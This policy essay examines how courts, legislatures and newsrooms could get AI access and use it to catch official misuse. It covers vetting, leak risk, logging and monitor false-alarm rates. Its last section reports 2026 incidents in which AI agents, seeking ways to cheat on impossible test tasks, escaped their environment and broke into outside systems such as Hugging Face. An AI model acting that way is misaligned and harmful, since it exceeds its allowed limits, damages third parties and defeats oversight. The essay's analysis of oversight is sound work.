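**Several suppliers.** A second supplier protects an overseer if the first raises its price, refuses a task or gives a biased answer. At $30 per user per month, it would cost an office of 50 another $18,000 a year, though the office could save money by using the second model only for matters that involve the first supplier. In Congress, delay is a bigger problem than price, since House security reviews often take more than a year for each tool. A second American supplier would not have helped the ICC much, because US sanctions bind all American companies.

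In its contract, an overseer can ask for several months' notice before the supplier cuts off access, a copy of its data in a usable format, and a written statement that investigating the supplier does not breach the terms of use. It can also forbid the supplier from keeping its queries, as government contracts often do. Forethought points out that the supplier then can't police how the government uses the AI. An overseer that wants the same privacy should therefore keep complete logs itself, so that others can check its work later.

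These terms take lawyers' time to negotiate and may raise the fee, and a small newsroom has little power to demand them unless it negotiates jointly with others. The terms also can't override the law. The main US licence for dealings with the ICC lasts 180 days, but nearly eleven months passed between the first report of the court's move from Microsoft and the report that the move was complete. An overseer that started planning only when it received notice would have run out of time.

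Overseers can run open-weight models on their own computers. Nobody can withdraw a model once an overseer has downloaded it, and its maker never sees the queries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old and can't cover models that companies keep from the public. A few months' lag matters little for searching documents, but more for the hardest analytical work.

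Self-hosting doesn't remove a model's bias. In Finke and Casper's test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b favoured OpenAI (*θ* = 0.047) at least as much as the company's closed models did, and DeepSeek's V3.2 had one of the highest scores (0.133). Google's open-weight Gemma 4 was slightly biased against Google. When a file concerns one company, it makes sense to use an open model from another.

The gpt-oss-120b model can run on a single data-centre graphics chip. A suitable machine costs perhaps $30,000 to $50,000, and an engineer to maintain it may cost $150,000 a year or more, so several newsrooms would do well to share both. The newsrooms would still depend on other companies for internet access and payments. In August 2026 the US designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that ran its own hosting services, as a terrorist group, though Italy does not designate it as one. According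 to Cybernews, the collective lost its web domain, PayPal account and bank account, and announced within days that it was closing.

A government can build and own computers for researchers, courts and watchdogs to use. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol for AI research. Overseers need far less computing, because running a model takes much less than training one. The $5.4 million that the Library of Congress requested for its research service's AI platform is closer to what one institution would need.

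Publicly owned software can still leave courts and legislatures dependent on the executive. The German government wholly owns the company that maintains openDesk, and the interior ministry backs the project. That suits the ICC, which was trying to escape American pressure. But a German court reviewing the interior ministry's surveillance would be relying on software from an organisation tied to one of the parties. A legislature or judiciary that wants independence from the executive would have to fund and run its own machines, or share them with other institutions under a board that ministers can't dismiss.

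## Who should get which capabilities, and how much misuse risk does that add?

An overseer that owns its own machines still can't use a model that the maker refuses to release. In 2026 AI companies held back some of their most capable systems, mainly because these are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The companies offer these systems through tiered access, which gives people and organisations different capabilities depending on who they are and how much vetting they have passed.

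### Rules for each capability

In Forethought's coup report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that developers can safely make most capabilities public, but they propose separate rules for four capabilities that could help someone seize power.

| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, including forecasting, political advice and persuasion | Everyone, if possible | Wide access stops one side from out-planning all the others |
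| Cyber, meaning finding and exploiting software flaws | People who defend critical systems first, others later | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them |
| AI research | The developer's employees, auditors and government AI safety institutes | Outsiders with weaker tools might miss a loyalty hidden in a model |
| Military research and weapons | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Wide sharing would itself be dangerous |

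If a developer thinks a strategy model is too risky to publish, the three authors want trusted outsiders to get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Their list of possible recipients includes journalists, civil-society groups, academics and members of several political parties. It doesn't include courts, although they want courts to help oversee any single national AI project. They also warn that even if everybody had the model, one side could still dominate if it had most of the computing power to run it.

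One proposal for cyber capabilities lists the organisations that oversee AI developers among the first to protect, along with the developers themselves and the armed forces. It also calls for several parties to monitor even defensive use, because a defender could secretly exploit a flaw instead of fixing it.

AI research is harder to regulate, because an auditor who tests for hidden loyalties may need to build a model that has one. One proposal is to allow such work, log it and later check the logs against each person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need approval from several people.

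Legislatures have a different role in military AI. Under one proposal, they would oversee weapons projects alongside the executive, which requires access to inspect the systems rather than use them. The proposal applies the same idea more widely, so that if a developer doesn't share a powerful strategy model with trusted outsiders, they should at least see the logs of how others use it.

### Coup risk and proliferation risk

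Wider sharing reduces the risk of a coup but can increase proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists or hostile states get hold of a capability. For a capability that could do serious harm, the authors' reasoning implies roughly this picture:

| Who has the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, unless one person gets round the safeguards and has it alone | Low |
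| One actor | Very high | Fairly low |
| Several trusted and independent actors | Much lower | Somewhat higher |
| Everyone | Lowest | Highest |

The first few holders probably provide most of the protection against a coup. Suppose a president who wants to seize power has a 30% chance of capturing or silencing each independent holder outside his control. His chance of removing all of them is 9% if there are two and about 0.2% if there are five, so another 45 holders would barely lower it.

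This works only if the holders are independent. Five agencies that report to the same president might all give in to pressure together, so they offer little more protection than one. The president would find it harder to capture a Senate committee, an appeals court and a newspaper at once.

### If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking

Each new holder adds about as much risk of a leak as the one before. If each holder has a 1% chance per year of leaking the capability or having it stolen, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak or theft among *n* holders in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

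| Holders | Chance of at least one leak a year | Average number of leaks a year | Chance of a leak if each holder's risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 39% |

The risk also builds up over time, so five holders face the same 39% chance over ten years as 50 holders face in one. Better security can offset a larger number of holders, since 50 holders with a 0.1% risk each are about as safe as five with a 1% risk each.

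The risk model is crude because most holders never possess the AI system, which stays on the company's computers. Holders send it requests through accounts that the company can watch and close. A thief with a stolen password can therefore use the system only until somebody notices, unlike one who copies its trained parameters and keeps it for good. If the company stopped nine out of ten password thieves before they did serious harm, the yearly chance of serious harm from 50 holders with a 1% risk each would be 5% instead of 39%.

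However, monitoring can be slow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that act without authorisation can also do harm when everyone with access is honest, a risk the model doesn't include.

Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 45 of the 50 have a 0.2% risk each and five careless ones have an 8% risk each. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Excluding the five careless holders would reduce that chance to about 9%. A strict security standard that excludes a few applicants may therefore reduce the risk more than a low limit on the number of holders.

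### Who had restricted access in 2026

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the first partners. The roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

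In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including ones in power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Partners must meet security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A court system or newspaper would struggle to pass a test based on how many people depend on its software.

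Parts of the US executive also wanted Mythos. On 14 April the White House budget office, OMB, told cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use the model, according to The Straits Times (*US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*). In June agency technology chiefs were still complaining that they had no clear direction from the White House, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, got full access that month, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

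The president signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It has three main provisions on access:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
- Developers can volunteer to give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
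- Developers can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators. It names neither Congress nor the federal courts, and it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress who has access.

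Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish the framework that put the order into effect (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public doesn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. Public models often refuse defenders' requests about hacking, and Daybreak reduces these refusals for approved users. In August, OpenAI also offered vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

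Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. OpenAI normally grants Daybreak Red only to organisations. Users need further approval for the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI says individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Companies and governments can also apply. By the end of November, OpenAI's criteria included the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

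| Programme | Who decides | Who can qualify | Could an overseer get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Organisations whose software many people depend on | Not under the main test |
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Individuals, companies and governments doing defensive work | Possibly, to protect its own systems |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Organisations doing advanced security testing | Possibly, for authorised tests |
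| Early federal access | Developers volunteer, and the NSA director defines the models | The federal government, then trusted partners | No stated role for Congress or the courts |

No published access criterion mentions courts, legislatures, newsrooms or watchdogs as overseers. OpenAI declined to name the first organisations to receive the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, so they may include some of these institutions. A newspaper's security team could apply to Daybreak as any other company's could, but the paper's investigative reporters could not use that access to probe a police database without the database owner's permission.

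Adding a few overseers to a programme of Glasswing's size would change the risk only slightly. If each of its 200 partners had a 1% yearly chance of a leak, there would be two leaks a year on average. Twenty overseers with the same risk would raise that to 2.2. If overseers were three times as likely to leak, perhaps because they have small security teams, the average would be 2.6. That increase matters, but it would be much smaller if each overseer limited access to a few trained people.

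### Who should do the vetting?

An executive that vets its overseers for access to AI can deny them that access. Suppose a Senate committee investigating the NSA wanted early access to a covered model. The NSA's director would have decided that the order covered the model, and the administration would help choose the trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could give the committee access anyway, but a company that wants government contracts might hesitate.

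In May 2025 two House Democrats, Gerald Connolly and Joseph Morelle, objected to attempts by DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, to gain access to the GAO. They wrote that the GAO "answers directly to Congress, not the executive branch" (Connolly and Morelle 2025). By the same reasoning, the executive branch should not decide which AI the GAO's auditors may use.

The executive has relevant expertise because its intelligence agencies know which people foreign spies are trying to recruit. It already investigates congressional staff who need security clearances, while members of Congress and federal judges see classified material without clearances. A reasonable compromise would let the executive run background checks and report its findings, but leave the decision about access to somebody else.

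AI companies know their models best and can close a suspicious account within minutes. But they have a conflict of interest when deciding who gets access. A company could cite security to refuse access to a newsroom that is investigating it, and nobody outside could check the reason if the list of recipients were secret. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for refusals and letting an outsider hear appeals.

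A government list of journalists who may use the best AI would work in a similar way to the English law that, until 1695, required printers to get official approval before they published. Officials could remove a newspaper after a hostile story, or editors might soften a story to stay on the list. The danger is plausible, given that in October 2025 most major American news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes because they would not accept the department's new rules for reporters.

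Any list would also leave out people who do useful work without a press card, such as the BBC listener who found the Mountbatten-Windsor email in the Epstein files. A vetting body could avoid deciding who is a journalist by setting security conditions that anyone could meet, such as an identity check, a physical key and a log of use. Daybreak's rules for individuals already work partly like this. Identity checks still create a record of who is investigating, so a body that reporters are unlikely to investigate should hold it.

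### Panels, secure rooms and a technical body

Congress, the courts and perhaps a group of news organisations could each appoint members to a joint panel that vets applicants. Congress has several ways to appoint officials without the president. According to First Branch Forecast's *Who Runs Congress’s Agencies?*, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office, and a board hires the Capitol Police chief.

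Each party should choose the same number of the panel's congressional members, because a party that controlled both chambers could otherwise fill those seats with allies. An evenly divided panel can deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does. If applicants needed a majority to get in, either party could then block a watchdog it disliked. Admitting applicants who met the security standard unless a majority objected would mean that a deadlock let them in.

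A developer could put a restricted model on computers in a locked room, where approved staff could use it under supervision. The US Census Bureau similarly lets researchers analyse confidential records at secure sites, and officials check the results before release. Ten workstations, each used for 2,000 hours a year, would provide 20,000 hours, enough for 100 investigations of 200 hours each. This would suit an audit office better than a newspaper working on a story overnight.

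Whoever runs the room where overseers use the AI can see what they are looking for. From 2009, Senate staff investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation programme read its records on computers at a site the agency provided. CIA employees searched the staff's part of the network, and the agency's director apologised in 2014. So neither the executive nor the AI company should run an overseer's room. The supervisors could seal the logs and open them only if the panel agreed there was evidence of misuse.

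Overseers could instead send their questions to one trusted technical organisation that has the restricted models and runs the work for them. In the leak example, replacing 50 holders with one would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 1%. But a thief who got into that organisation might learn what all 50 overseers were investigating, and a president would need to capture only one institution.

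Existing government AI institutes aren't independent enough for this job, since the American one belongs to the Commerce Department and the British one to the science ministry. The GAO is a better candidate in the United States because it works for Congress and has experience testing agencies' computer security, though the president nominates its head. A university could do the work for newsrooms if it didn't depend on grants from the AI companies concerned.

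Two or three such bodies with different owners would probably be the best compromise for the most dangerous capabilities, because they would keep the number of holders small without giving any of them a monopoly. Their staff could refuse a request that looked like an attempt to break into somebody else's computers. Judging each request is easier than predicting, when vetting an applicant, how they will use the capability over a year.

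### When overseers misuse AI themselves

Overseers can abuse their powers too. In the early 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy used a Senate subcommittee to accuse government employees of communist sympathies on little evidence. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that Congress may not expose people's private affairs unless doing so serves its lawmaking work. But judges rarely stop an inquiry at the start, and a hearing can quickly damage a career.

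AI makes it easier to run an unfair inquiry. A committee chair with two million subpoenaed emails could ask for every embarrassing message from his opponents' allies, even those unrelated to the inquiry. Staff once needed months to do this. Giving the minority party the same documents and tools would help, because its staff could find the messages that put a quotation in context. The committee could also keep a log of its searches that both parties can read.

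Newsrooms have also misused intrusive tools. Reporters at the News of the World, a British tabloid, hacked the voicemail of politicians, celebrities and a murdered schoolgirl, and its owner closed the paper in 2011. A model with strong cyber capabilities would be dangerous in a newsroom like that, which is a good reason to give newsrooms cyber tools only for protecting their own systems, or to let a technical body handle any tests of other people's systems.

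Individuals and groups can also use records requests to harass an official. Suppose a campaigner has AI write 400 different requests for one election official's emails. If each takes three hours to answer, her office spends 1,200 hours on them, most of a year's work for one person. Any public chatbot can write such requests, so withholding restricted models from watchdogs would not prevent this. Agencies could reduce the harm by grouping similar requests and publishing one answer.

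Targeted persuasion is the misuse with the strongest experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive than the experts even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

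The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The participants had agreed to be studied, whereas many voters would ignore a message from a stranger. People may also find it easier to give to a well-known charity than to abandon a political party. But an AI system could hold 100,000 conversations in a day, which would take a canvasser 2,500 days at 40 a day.

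Legislative offices have an unusual opportunity to misuse AI for persuasion, because they receive thousands of letters describing constituents' worries. An office could use them to write each person a tailored argument for a partisan investigation or the member's re-election. American lawmakers may not use official resources for campaigning, but the line between informing voters and persuading them is easy to blur. A clear rule would forbid offices from using casework letters to target political messages and require any AI that writes to constituents to identify itself as AI.

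The persuasion results complicate Forethought's advice to share strategy capabilities widely, since persuasion is among them. Forethought thinks publishing these capabilities is unlikely to be catastrophic, which may still be true, but the experiments suggest the harm would not be trivial. The experiments also strengthen the case against letting one side keep such a tool to itself. Forethought would also require models to be truthful and not to influence people covertly, which would limit every user, not just selected ones.

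### Which oversight tasks need restricted capabilities?

| Task | What the overseer needs | Are restricted capabilities necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records, checking budgets, researching law | A public model, or sometimes older software | No |
| Protecting its own computers | Security staff and good cyber tools | Helpful against skilled hackers |
| Testing the security of an agency's system | Cyber tools and the legal right to run the test | Sometimes |
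| Checking a company's claim that a model is dangerous | Supervised use of that model | Usually |
| Looking for a hidden loyalty in a model | AI research tools and access to the model's internals | Yes, for specialist auditors |
| Resisting a leader with superhuman strategic advice | A comparable model and enough computing power | Yes, if the leader's model is secret |

Suppose an audit office wants to know whether criminals could break into a welfare ministry's new payment system. Under Daybreak's rules, the office would need the ministry's permission to test it, so a ministry with something to hide could refuse. Access to a restricted model would not help until the law gave the auditors a right to test. With that right, the office could ask a technical body to examine a copy of the software, and the ministry could fix the flaws before the auditors published their report.

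Most everyday oversight work is in the top row of the table. The restricted programmes of 2026 mainly limit access to cyber capabilities, and a judge reading a brief or a reporter searching leaked files doesn't need those. But when a company withholds a whole model because it is good at hacking, overseers also lose access to its better reading and planning.

OpenAI eventually avoided much of this problem with Astra by giving ordinary customers the model with standard safeguards and reserving the less restricted version for approved organisations. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos entirely, although 9to5Mac reported in early June that the company planned to release models of the same class to all customers. Overseers would benefit if companies quickly separated the dangerous part of a model, and this would require no vetting.

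The US Senate's own ban on AI agents is a more immediate obstacle than its lack of access to restricted models. The sergeant at arms could lift the ban without asking the NSA or an AI company to vet anyone.

The case for restricted access is strongest for the last three tasks in the table, which need a small number of specialists. The last task depends on a kind of AI that may not exist yet, but there is reason to build a vetting panel for it early. The government's head start on a covered model lasts at most 30 days, and Congress would probably need longer than that just to agree on the panel's members.

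## Could AI-equipped overseers catch people misusing AI?

Overseers who obtain good AI still have to find misuse before they can stop it. Suppose an official at an immigration agency has the agency's AI system compile files on people who organised protests against it. An overseer would have to complete five steps:

1. Notice a first sign, such as a complaint, a leak or an odd line in a contract.
2. Obtain the records, by request, subpoena or court order.
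3. Interpret them, which may mean reading thousands of AI sessions to find the few about protesters.
4. Establish who was responsible, whether the official, a supervisor who gave the order or the supplier who set up the system.
5. Compel a remedy, such as deleting the files, disciplining the official or compensating the protesters.

AI helps overseers most with interpreting records. It can also give them an early sign of misuse where they already have data to scan, and help establish who was responsible by putting messages, log-ins and approvals in chronological order. It can draft a subpoena, but it can't force an agency to comply.

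An overseer must succeed at every step to stop an abuse, which limits what better interpretation can achieve. Suppose the chances of success are 20% for noticing a sign, 60% for interpreting the records and 50% for each of the other three steps. The overseer then stops 1.5% of abuses. If AI raises the chance of interpreting the records correctly to 95%, the overseer stops 2.4%. Raising the chance of noticing a sign to 60% instead would triple the share of abuses stopped, from 1.5% to 4.5%.

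Companies can misuse AI in ways that are just as hard to notice. An insurer could let software reject claims while telling customers that a doctor had made the decision, and few customers would have reason to doubt it.

### Claude and the raid in Venezuela

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partner Palantir, a data company, in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. According to The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026), the Pentagon, the White House and both companies did not confirm the report, and Reuters could not verify it.

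More came out because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over the company's limits on military use. A Pentagon official declared that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic put press reports naming the Maduro raid into the court record. The appeals court that ruled in September did not identify the operation, but according to Martinez's *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026), it mentioned Anthropic's suggestion that the aim was to capture a foreign head of state. Nobody has disclosed what Claude did in the operation.

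The first sign therefore came from a newspaper, and a lawsuit produced some of the records. None of these accounts mentions an AI tool helping with the discovery. They also don't show misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

Anthropic could not have found misuse on its own. Its limits on military use exist only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

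Anthropic can monitor its ordinary customers more closely, because its commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic revealed an Iran-linked adversary's attempt to use Claude to target American naval forces. A company may therefore know more about how a hostile foreign user uses its AI than about how its own government does.

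The episode may also discourage suppliers from asking questions, because the Pentagon listed the executive's remark among its reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The California court found that the Pentagon's penalties were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

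### Contracts and emails from California's courts

CalMatters learned how California courts use AI by sending them public records requests. Of the 51 trial courts that had replied by May 2026, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Most of the state's trial courts had written policies on generative AI, because the state's Judicial Council required courts to adopt one before using the technology.

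The emails and contracts were more revealing than the policies. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the AI clerk company Learned Hand, suggested that the Riverside court begin with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the most paperwork, including death penalty petitions and parole revocations.

A Los Angeles judge then anonymously told reporters about a lunch at which two senior judges said the tool might one day help with petitions under the Racial Justice Act. That law lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. Klapper and the court's executive officer denied any such plan, but a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits that use.

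Again, no account credits AI with a part in the discovery. A language model could have compared the officials' denials with the contract in seconds, and would be useful for reading the files of 51 courts. But reporters had the contract only because California law entitled them to request it, and they knew about the lunch only because a judge disclosed it. The investigation also did not produce a remedy, and neither court would say whether the people whose cases it used for testing knew about the tool.

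### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay often ruinous sums. Its software scored applications for risk, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The first signs came from the parents. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used one childcare agency, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. When some parents received their files, many pages were completely blacked out.

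The Dutch data protection regulator, which could demand records, concluded in 2020 that the authority had handled nationality data unlawfully. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. AI tools played no known part in any of this.

Modern AI could have grouped the families' complaints years earlier and, with the authority's data, tested whether the software flagged foreigners more often. It could not have read the blacked-out pages. In 2017 a legal adviser inside the authority wrote a memo, made public only in 2020, saying that the authority had acted unlawfully towards parents. An outsider with a search tool and the authority's files would probably have found the memo in an afternoon, but no outsider had the files.

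The courts were slow too. Until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's rule that a parent with a small error in the paperwork could lose the whole benefit. That rule was part of the problem, and an overseer that examined only the software would have missed it.

### Logs as official records

All three cases depended on records kept for another reason. Forethought's 2026 post proposes logging government AI use. Those logs would be federal records, which US agencies may not destroy without the National Archives' approval. A useful log would include the user, the time, the prompt, the files the AI opened, its answer and the model version.

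The agency and its inspector general could see all of it. The GAO and congressional committees could ask for parts, and journalists could request whatever isn't classified or private.

Some evidence suggests that logs help catch individual wrongdoers. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley about 12 cases in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance tools. One man looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit of the search logs caught him four days later. Other cases came to light only because the employee confessed. The audits caught people who broke the agency's rules, and would be much less likely to catch a programme that the agency's leaders had approved.

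Contracts that forbid the AI company from keeping data create another gap. Agencies have a good reason to want these contracts, because spies could steal state secrets from a company that kept the agencies' prompts. But a committee that subpoenaed the company would get nothing. The agency's own log would be the only copy, and officials with something to hide might be able to edit it.

Two cheap measures would help the GAO detect altered or incomplete logs. Every night the agency could send the GAO a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character. The GAO would learn nothing about the contents but could later tell whether the agency had changed them. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal sessions that nobody logged, so the GAO could also compare the log with the supplier's bills. Even a supplier that keeps no prompts has to count usage to charge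 for it. If the bills covered 20% more text than the log did, auditors would know to ask about the difference.

Neither measure catches an official who uses a chatbot on a personal phone. Logs also contain sensitive information about ordinary people, such as tax and medical details, so they need strict limits on who can read them.

### A million sessions and a hundred abuses

No committee can read every log, so Forethought proposes software that flags suspicious AI behaviour, ideally to Congress or to a court like the one that approves intelligence wiretaps. Its report on coups also says that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup.

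Suppose an agency logs 1,000,000 AI sessions in a year, and 100 of them are abusive. A monitor catches 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each alert, the reviews take about 5,000 hours, a year of full-time work for two or three people.

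| Share of innocent sessions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5,045 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 545 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 95 hours |

A large committee could pay for 5,000 hours of review. The bigger problem is that a reviewer who dismisses 111 false alerts for every real one will probably start to dismiss real ones too. Reviewers would also be reading the innocent work of thousands of employees.

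Grouping the alerts by employee would make abusers much easier to identify. Suppose 10,000 employees each ran 100 sessions, and five of them committed all the abuses, 20 each. An innocent employee would have one false alert on average, while each of the five would have about 19 alerts. If false alerts fell at random, an innocent employee's chance of getting eight or more would be roughly one in 100,000, so the five would stand out.

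But false alerts aren't spread randomly across users. A government lawyer who defends the agency in lawsuits about protests would trigger the monitor every week. Forethought recommends that AI companies review patterns of use alongside each user's role and duties, which would clear the lawyer. Grouping alerts also fails when someone needs only one session to misuse the AI. A minister's aide who asks once for a list of critics with unpaid taxes would have a single alert, just like thousands of innocent colleagues.

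The 90% figure also needs testing, since officials who know about the monitor will word their requests carefully. Auditors could slip 100 invented abuses into the log and count how many the monitor flags. If it flagged 90, its real success rate with abuses of that kind would be between about 82% and 95%. The auditors would learn little about how well it catches abuses they hadn't thought of.

The wiretap court would struggle to follow up thousands of alerts, because its 11 judges mostly rule on applications from government lawyers and have no investigators. A committee can investigate, but a chair from the president's party may ignore the alerts, and one from the other party may leak them. Sending the same alerts to both the court and the committee would make them harder to suppress. If the agency runs the monitor, it could also loosen the rules or classify the alerts so highly that few people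 are allowed to read them.

The September ruling for the Pentagon might deter companies from building such alerts voluntarily. RedState quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain uses, which was enough for the Pentagon to exclude the company. The Pentagon could probably exclude a supplier at least as easily if its model reported users to Congress. Congress would therefore have to require the alerts by law, and the president could veto the bill.

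### Auditing secret programmes

Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. Cleared auditors could read the logs, interview staff and run their own tests on an agency's system, then report to the committees responsible. The public might see only a summary. AI would be useful because auditors would have the whole log, and a model running on the agency's secure computers could search it without the records leaving the building.

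Money alone would not give the GAO access to the most secret records. US law lets it sue for most agency documents, but not for those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An agency that wanted to avoid an audit would have a reason to describe its work that way.

Agencies can also black out whatever they prefer not to explain, as the Dutch tax authority did. Forethought's coup report recommends that independent auditors see enough of an AI company's information to check that its redactions are justified. The same rule would suit government agencies. Audits are also slow, and the GAO can only recommend changes.

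### People who tell Congress

The remaining proposal is to let whistleblowers in national security agencies take their concerns to Congress. In all three cases above, somebody inside or close to the institution supplied something that outsiders couldn't have obtained. An employee may also know why a supervisor gave an order, which is rarely recorded in a log.

Senior officials can block complaints made through existing channels. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. A direct route to Congress would remove that obstacle, though a whistleblower could still lose her job, and members of Congress could leak what she told them.

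Forethought's coup report recommends that AI companies share sensitive information with several legislators from every major party, so that one party can't suppress it. Whistleblowers could send their complaints to the same group. Whistleblower protections should also cover suppliers' employees, who may notice a worrying use of their product before any official does.

AI could help a committee quickly check a complaint against the logs. A complaint would also largely solve the false-alarm problem, because staff would know whose sessions to read. But people can only report misuse they know about. If AI did most of the immigration agency's work, the only people who knew about the files on protesters might be the official who asked for them and the technician who maintains the logs.

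## Could AI-equipped overseers detect misaligned AI systems?

A misaligned system can do harm that no official asked for, so there may be no whistleblower. In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during training or tests, although nobody had told them to. These incidents are the best evidence so far of who notices such behaviour and how long it takes.

### Who noticed in 2026

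| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
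| Gemini and three companies | May | The testing firm Irregular, which told Google in late July | After the Wall Street Journal asked Google | More than 3 months |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack.

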